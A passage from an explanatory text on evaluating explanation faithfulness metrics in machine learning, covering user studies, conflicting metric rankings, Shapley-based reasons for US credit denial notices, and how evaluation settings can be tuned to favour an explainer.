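People who had received useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than those who had received empty ones. Their errors were not quite significantly smaller than those of the group without explanations (p = 0.073), but their cash bonuses, which shrank with each year of error, were significantly larger. However, the two groups given explanations reported equivalent satisfaction with the agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, though this result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048).

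When people rated how much the explanations had helped them understand, the two groups' answers were neither significantly different nor demonstrably equivalent. People who gave higher ratings tended to make smaller errors on the test (a correlation of −0.32), as did those who were more satisfied with the practice session (−0.39). Satisfaction with the agent had almost no correlation with error (−0.07). Shymanski and colleagues conclude that people's ratings reflect how well they did more than which explanations they received. Participants saw their errors as they went along and took the final survey after the test, so some may have judged the explanations by their own results.

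This is a fair test because the right order was known in advance, just as C and D are clear cases for testing a faithfulness formula. The result supports measuring what people can do, as Lage and colleagues did when they timed readers, more than it supports abandoning studies with people. But people's performance doesn't show whether an explanation describes how the agent reached its answers. The researchers wrote the useful explanations from the pension rules, and the same sentences would have taught people just as much if the agent had worked in a completely different way. Anyone who plans to rely on satisfaction ratings can first mix a few empty explanations in with the real ones and check whether people rate the empty ones lower.

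## Choosing a metric for a purpose and reading its score: reasons for credit denials

Tests like these can expose a metric that gives random numbers better scores than real explanations, but they can't settle which metric to use when two work as designed and still rank the same explanations differently. Anyone checking a real explanation must choose one anyway. Shanklin and colleagues ask what could justify that choice, using the list of reasons that American lenders give rejected applicants as their test case.

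### The three parts of a faithfulness metric

Shanklin and colleagues split a faithfulness metric into comparisons, assessment and aggregation. The comparisons are the altered inputs the model is run on. The assessment is a rule for what counts in the explanation's favour on each input. The aggregation combines the assessments into one score. For infidelity on pairs in the small model, the comparisons were the six inputs with two features removed, the assessment was the squared error in the predicted fall, and the aggregation was an average.

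The table describes eight metrics in this way. PGI and PGU (prediction gap on important and unimportant features) come from the OpenXAI benchmark.

| Metric | Altered inputs | What counts in the explanation's favour | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Any chosen set of changes | A small error in the predicted fall | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features removed | Falls that follow the sums of the attributions | Correlation |
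| Comprehensiveness | Top features removed | A large fall | One comparison |
| AOPC | Top features replaced, step by step | A large fall | Average |
| PGI | Top features disturbed by noise | A large change in either direction | Average |
| Sufficiency | Only the top features kept | A small fall | One comparison |
| Insertion | Top features restored, step by step | A high output | Average |
| PGU | All other features disturbed by noise | A small change in either direction | Average |

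Changing any one part can change the winner. We saw this with the comparisons, where the correlation put B ahead when we removed one feature at a time and A ahead when we removed two. Changing the assessment can have the same effect. Suppose disturbing a top-ranked feature raises the output by 2. AOPC counts this as −2 and PGI as +2, so explainers that rank features by absolute size will tend to score better on PGI.

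The result also depends on how we combine the errors. On pairs, A and B tied on infidelity, with four errors of 0.5 for A and a single error of 1 for B. If we replace the average of the squared errors with the median, B scores better, with 0 against A's 0.25. If we use the largest squared error instead, A scores better, with 0.25 against B's 1. An engineer who can't tolerate one big mistake would want to use the largest error.

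The scheme covers only metrics that keep the model fixed and look at its outputs, so it leaves out ROAR, which trains new models.

### Opposite rankings with no measurement error

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can contradict one another. They construct an example, a model with four features, each either on or off, in which switching a feature on never lowers the output.

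| Features switched on | Output |
|---|---|
| All four | 20 |
| All but x₁ | 8 |
| All but x₂ | 17 |
| All but x₃ | 18 |
| All but x₄ | 19 |
| x₁ and x₂ only | 1 |
| x₂ and x₃ only | 7 |
| x₃ and x₄ only | 6 |
| x₁ and x₄ only | 5 |

They then score three explanations of the output 20, which we call E, F and G. They compute infidelity by removing one feature at a time, and the other two metrics from each explanation's two highest-ranked features.

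| Explanation | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E = (12, 3, 2, 1) | x₁, x₂ | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| F = (2, 4, 3, 1) | x₂, x₃ | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| G = (2, 1, 4, 3) | x₃, x₄ | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one metric. E's numbers exactly equal the drops in output from removing each feature alone. F's top two features by themselves keep the output at 7, higher than either of the other pairs does. Removing G's top two features lowers the output the most, to 1.

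Shanklin and colleagues designed this model to produce the conflict, so it doesn't show how often the metrics disagree in practice. But better measurement could not remove the disagreement, because nothing in the model is estimated or sampled, and there is no training data from which the altered inputs could differ.

### Why metrics disagree

Many researchers still treat disagreement mainly as a measurement problem. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, call the field's metrics fragmented and easy to manipulate. They want standard metrics that resist tampering, with adjustments for sectors such as finance. This diagnosis fits some cases. For example, two laboratories might agree to measure how far the output falls when realistic content replaces the top-ranked pixels, but use different image generators. Better generators should bring their scores closer together, but would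 not help with E, F and G.

Another possibility is that researchers mean different things by "faithfulness", as people do by "fairness". One might require an explanation to match the model's internal computation, while another might only require that removing the named features lowers the output. Shanklin and colleagues reply that all eight metrics share a standard, since each checks whether a claim about the model's outputs is correct. But they considered only metrics that examine outputs, so this agreement partly results from their selection. Parcalabescu and Frank dispute the standard itself, arguing that tests of outputs can measure only self-consistency.

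Shanklin and colleagues think faithfulness is incompletely specified. It requires an explanation's claim about the model to be accurate, but when the explanation is a list of numbers or features, someone has to specify what that claim is. They can base that choice on the explanation's form, the rules that govern it or its purpose.

This seems right for metrics like the eight in the table, but it doesn't make them all equally good for a given job. If a developer wants the numbers to predict how far the output will fall, the model's outputs determine how well they do, and C does badly. Sarpong and Commey similarly call the question of which of two explanations is correct "usually ill-posed", because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Shanklin and colleagues require the choice to suit a particular use, not just a preference.

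### What lenders must tell rejected applicants

In the United States, a lender that turns down an application must give the applicant its principal reasons or explain how to request them. The requirement comes from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and from Regulation B, which implements the act. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, points out that citing internal policies or a failure to reach the qualifying score isn't enough.

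The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the official commentary on the regulation. According to its *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

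If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. The commentary therefore requires the explanation to be faithful, even if that makes it less plausible.

In a later circular, the CFPB told lenders using AI that they could pick reasons from its sample forms only if those were the specific, actual reasons. It withdrew the circular in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues note that the act and the commentary still apply.

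Congress wanted the notices to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders who must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. The notices are also meant to help applicants improve their chances next time or spot errors in their records.

### Picking reasons with Shapley values

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) propose a way to find the reasons a machine learning model denied someone credit. They worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for the procedure.

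The lender groups related features, such as several measures of credit history, into factors and chooses an approved applicant or profile as a reference. It then calculates each factor's Shapley value for the predicted log-odds of default, using the reference's values as the baseline. The factors with the largest Shapley values become the reasons for the denial.

For a traditional scorecard, which adds up points for each factor, a factor's Shapley value is the difference in points between the applicant and the reference. Averaging this difference over applicants whose total was at or slightly above the passing score reproduces one of the commentary's two example methods, which picks the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below that group's average. The commentary also allows any method with substantially similar results.

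Zest AI's *Model explainability reexplained* (2025), a guide from a company that sells credit models, calls Shapley's mathematics "the only defensible way" to explain how such models make decisions. Shapley proved that only his rule meets certain conditions, but the proof doesn't determine which reference a lender should use or establish that the factors with the largest shares are the ones to disclose.

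### Choosing the reference

Nair and colleagues write that their method works with any reference, such as a profile with near-maximum values, the median applicant, or the closest point at which the model would have approved the application. The last option shows applicants the smallest change they need, but the reference then differs for each applicant, which may be hard to explain to customers.

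Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the passing score, because a notice should explain why the lender denied the application instead of approving it. Applicants need to know where they fell short of qualifying, which may differ from where they fall short of an ideal customer. One of the two methods in the commentary supports this, since it compares the applicant with those who narrowly passed. The other compares the applicant with all applicants, so the regulation permits a reference near the passing score but doesn't require one. In their illustration, Nair and colleagues used a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each feature.

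Even "near the passing score" leaves a choice of which applicants to use for comparison. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated an applicant with a serious recent delinquency who was using 53% of the available credit. (Sudjianto is also one of the Wells Fargo researchers.) Delinquency contributed most to the gap in scores between this applicant and a broad sample of applicants who narrowly passed. Revolving credit contributed most when the comparison group was successful applicants with more similar delinquency histories, who used 27% of their credit on average.

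The model and the applicant were the same in both comparisons. If people in the comparison group have also missed payments, missed payments can't explain much of the gap. The second comparison may be more useful to an applicant who can pay down a credit card but can't erase a delinquency. The first better shows what separates the applicant from successful applicants as a whole.

Sudjianto and Burakov also calculate how much a factor adds to the information about default in the rest of the record. Suppose applicants with a given record default 10% of the time, or 20% once we know their card borrowing. Taking the borrowing into account multiplies the odds of default by 2.25. That may interest a credit analyst, but it isn't a reason for denial under the regulation, because it describes risk among applicants in general rather than how the model scored this one.

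### Factors that matter only together

How to treat interactions is harder to settle. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit utilisation together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The Shapley calculation splits the 4 equally, as it did with the product x₃x₄, so the first two factors get 2 each and a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries.

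But correcting the utilisation figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the factors named in the notice. If that figure were wrong in the credit report, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

The example can be taken further by scoring three possible notices in three ways. "Correcting" a factor means replacing it with the reference's value.

| Notice | Average Shapley value | Correcting each factor alone: total of the two falls | Correcting both factors: fall |
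|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 2.75 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Delinquency and utilisation | 2.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Short history and utilisation | 2 | 8 | 4 |

A different notice ranks first in each column. The middle column counts the same 4 units twice for the last notice, and the Shapley column avoids this. But Shanklin and colleagues point out that the Shapley ranking is right only if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of the gap, and the regulation doesn't require that reading.

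The middle column is closer to what an applicant wants to know, but it fails when two factors are bad and either one is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting only one then changes nothing, so neither is assigned any importance, just as neither feature was when we masked them one at a time in max(x₁, x₂).

The last column gives the comprehensiveness of the notice as a whole. This metric handles both cases and suits an applicant who can act on everything in the notice. But the score would be the same if the notice named short history instead of utilisation, and an applicant who saw only one of these factors might miss an error in the other. Here the lender could avoid the problem by naming all four factors, but many models use far more factors than a notice can usefully list.

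Shanklin and colleagues also rewrite the Wells Fargo procedure as a faithfulness metric. The metric replaces groups of factors and correlates the fall in log-odds with the share of the notice's factors that the group contains. With four factors, each group of one or three has twice the weight of each group of two. The three notices score 0.69, 0.60 and 0.43, and their order always matches that of the average Shapley values. A notice chosen by the procedure therefore gets the best possible score on this metric, so that score is not evidence that the procedure chose the right reasons.

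A lender could also try different references and ranking rules until an embarrassing reason drops off the list. Regulators could make this harder by requiring lenders to fix and justify both before seeing the results.

### Settings that favour a chosen explainer

Researchers who compare explainers have similar freedom. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) searched for settings that would help a chosen explainer in a deletion test. They varied how many pixels the test removed at a time, whether it replaced them with noise or blurring, and whether the attributions were normalised. All 18 combinations used options common in published work.

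The table shows the results for PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays. The explainers are layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the size of the gradient, and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling. Lower scores are better.

| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Gradient size | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial settings) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
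| Gradient size | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Any of the three explainers could come first, though not on every dataset. On ImageNet photographs and pictures of clothing, gradient size scored best whichever explainer the search favoured. A researcher could also get a misleading result without cheating, because copying one reasonable set of settings from an earlier paper could produce any row of the table.

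Wickstrøm and colleagues also tuned the settings for one explainer at a time. On handwritten digits, LRP's score improved from 25.20 to 7.86. Part of this improvement probably comes from a change in the number of steps in the test, because the scores appear to be sums over those steps. Removing 56 pixels at a time instead of 28 cuts the test of a 784-pixel image from 28 steps to 14, which would roughly halve the sum even if the heat map were equally good.

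As a remedy, they rank the explainers under every combination of settings and average the ranks. On a scale where 0 is best, LRP averaged 0.29 over all the datasets, KernelSHAP 0.31 and gradient size 0.41. The first two are effectively tied, because the ranks varied widely between settings, with standard deviations of 0.14 to 0.31. Averaging makes the result harder to manipulate, but it gives every setting equal weight. If blurring suits the purpose and noise doesn't, including the ranks under noise makes the average less relevant. Average ranks are more useful when nobody has a good reason to prefer one setting.

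### Reading a reported score

The right metric depends on what the explanation has to establish, because a good score for one claim may be irrelevant to another. If a credit denial notice is meant to show applicants what to fix, a metric that removes features one at a time may miss penalties that apply when either of two factors is bad.

The next thing to check is the settings, since the same heat map can score well or badly depending on them. Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for papers that report attributions. It includes the exact output explained, what counts as a feature, the baseline, the number of samples, and at least one measure of faithfulness or stability (the detailed version includes one of each). The exact output matters because averaging probabilities gives a different result from averaging log-odds. The average of log-odds of 0 and 4 is 2, but converting them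 to probabilities, averaging those and converting back gives 1.05. Shapley values for one scale therefore can't simply be converted to the other. Shanklin and colleagues would also want papers to report why a metric was chosen, which the checklist omits.

A score also needs to be compared with a random control on the same model and data, because random orderings scored differently on each network in the semiconductor wafer tests. Dembinsky and colleagues recommend such comparisons even where no established benchmark exists. For smooth heat maps, random patches are a fairer control than scattered pixels.

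An average score can hide failures. An explainer whose top features lower the output by 0.9 on two-thirds of inputs and by nothing on the rest has an average of 0.6, the same as one whose top features lower it by 0.6 on every input. Someone who must act on a single explanation should prefer the consistent explainer, or at least find out which inputs the other one fails on. A histogram of scores would show the difference, as would the share of inputs on which one explainer beats the other.

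One metric is rarely enough, because a good score may come from a quirk of the formula. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest using several complementary metrics with different but reasonable settings. It is best to report the scores separately, since researchers haven't agreed on how to combine them. If we score robustness, simplicity and faithfulness from 0 to 1 and take the average, an explanation like C could get 1 for robustness, 1 for simplicity and 0 for faithfulness. Its average of 0.67 would beat that of an explanation that scored 0.6 on all three.

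When two explainers disagree, Sarpong and Commey advise checking that both explain the same output in terms of the same features, then comparing their baselines and sampling error. There is a real disagreement to report only if all of these match.

It is safest to use scores only to rank explainers within one model and one dataset. Wickstrøm and colleagues point out that settings have to suit the data. For example, replacing pixels with black may be reasonable in ordinary photographs, but it changes almost nothing in images with a black background. So an explainer that scores 20 on X-rays and 15 on clothing doesn't necessarily work better on clothing. Average ranks are also hard to compare between studies, because they depend on which other explainers each study included.

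No general threshold defines a good score. Dembinsky and colleagues list practical thresholds among the field's open problems, and a universal one may be impossible because the best achievable score depends on the model. In the small model, for example, no attribution can get an infidelity below 0.056 on pairs.

A purpose can sometimes supply the threshold that a metric lacks. A lender could require that correcting all the factors in a notice be enough to get the application approved. If the log-odds for the applicant in the earlier example were 6 above the cutoff, the notice naming delinquency and utilisation would pass, because correcting both lowers the log-odds by 7. The notice with the highest Shapley values would fail, because correcting its two factors lowers the log-odds by only 5.5.
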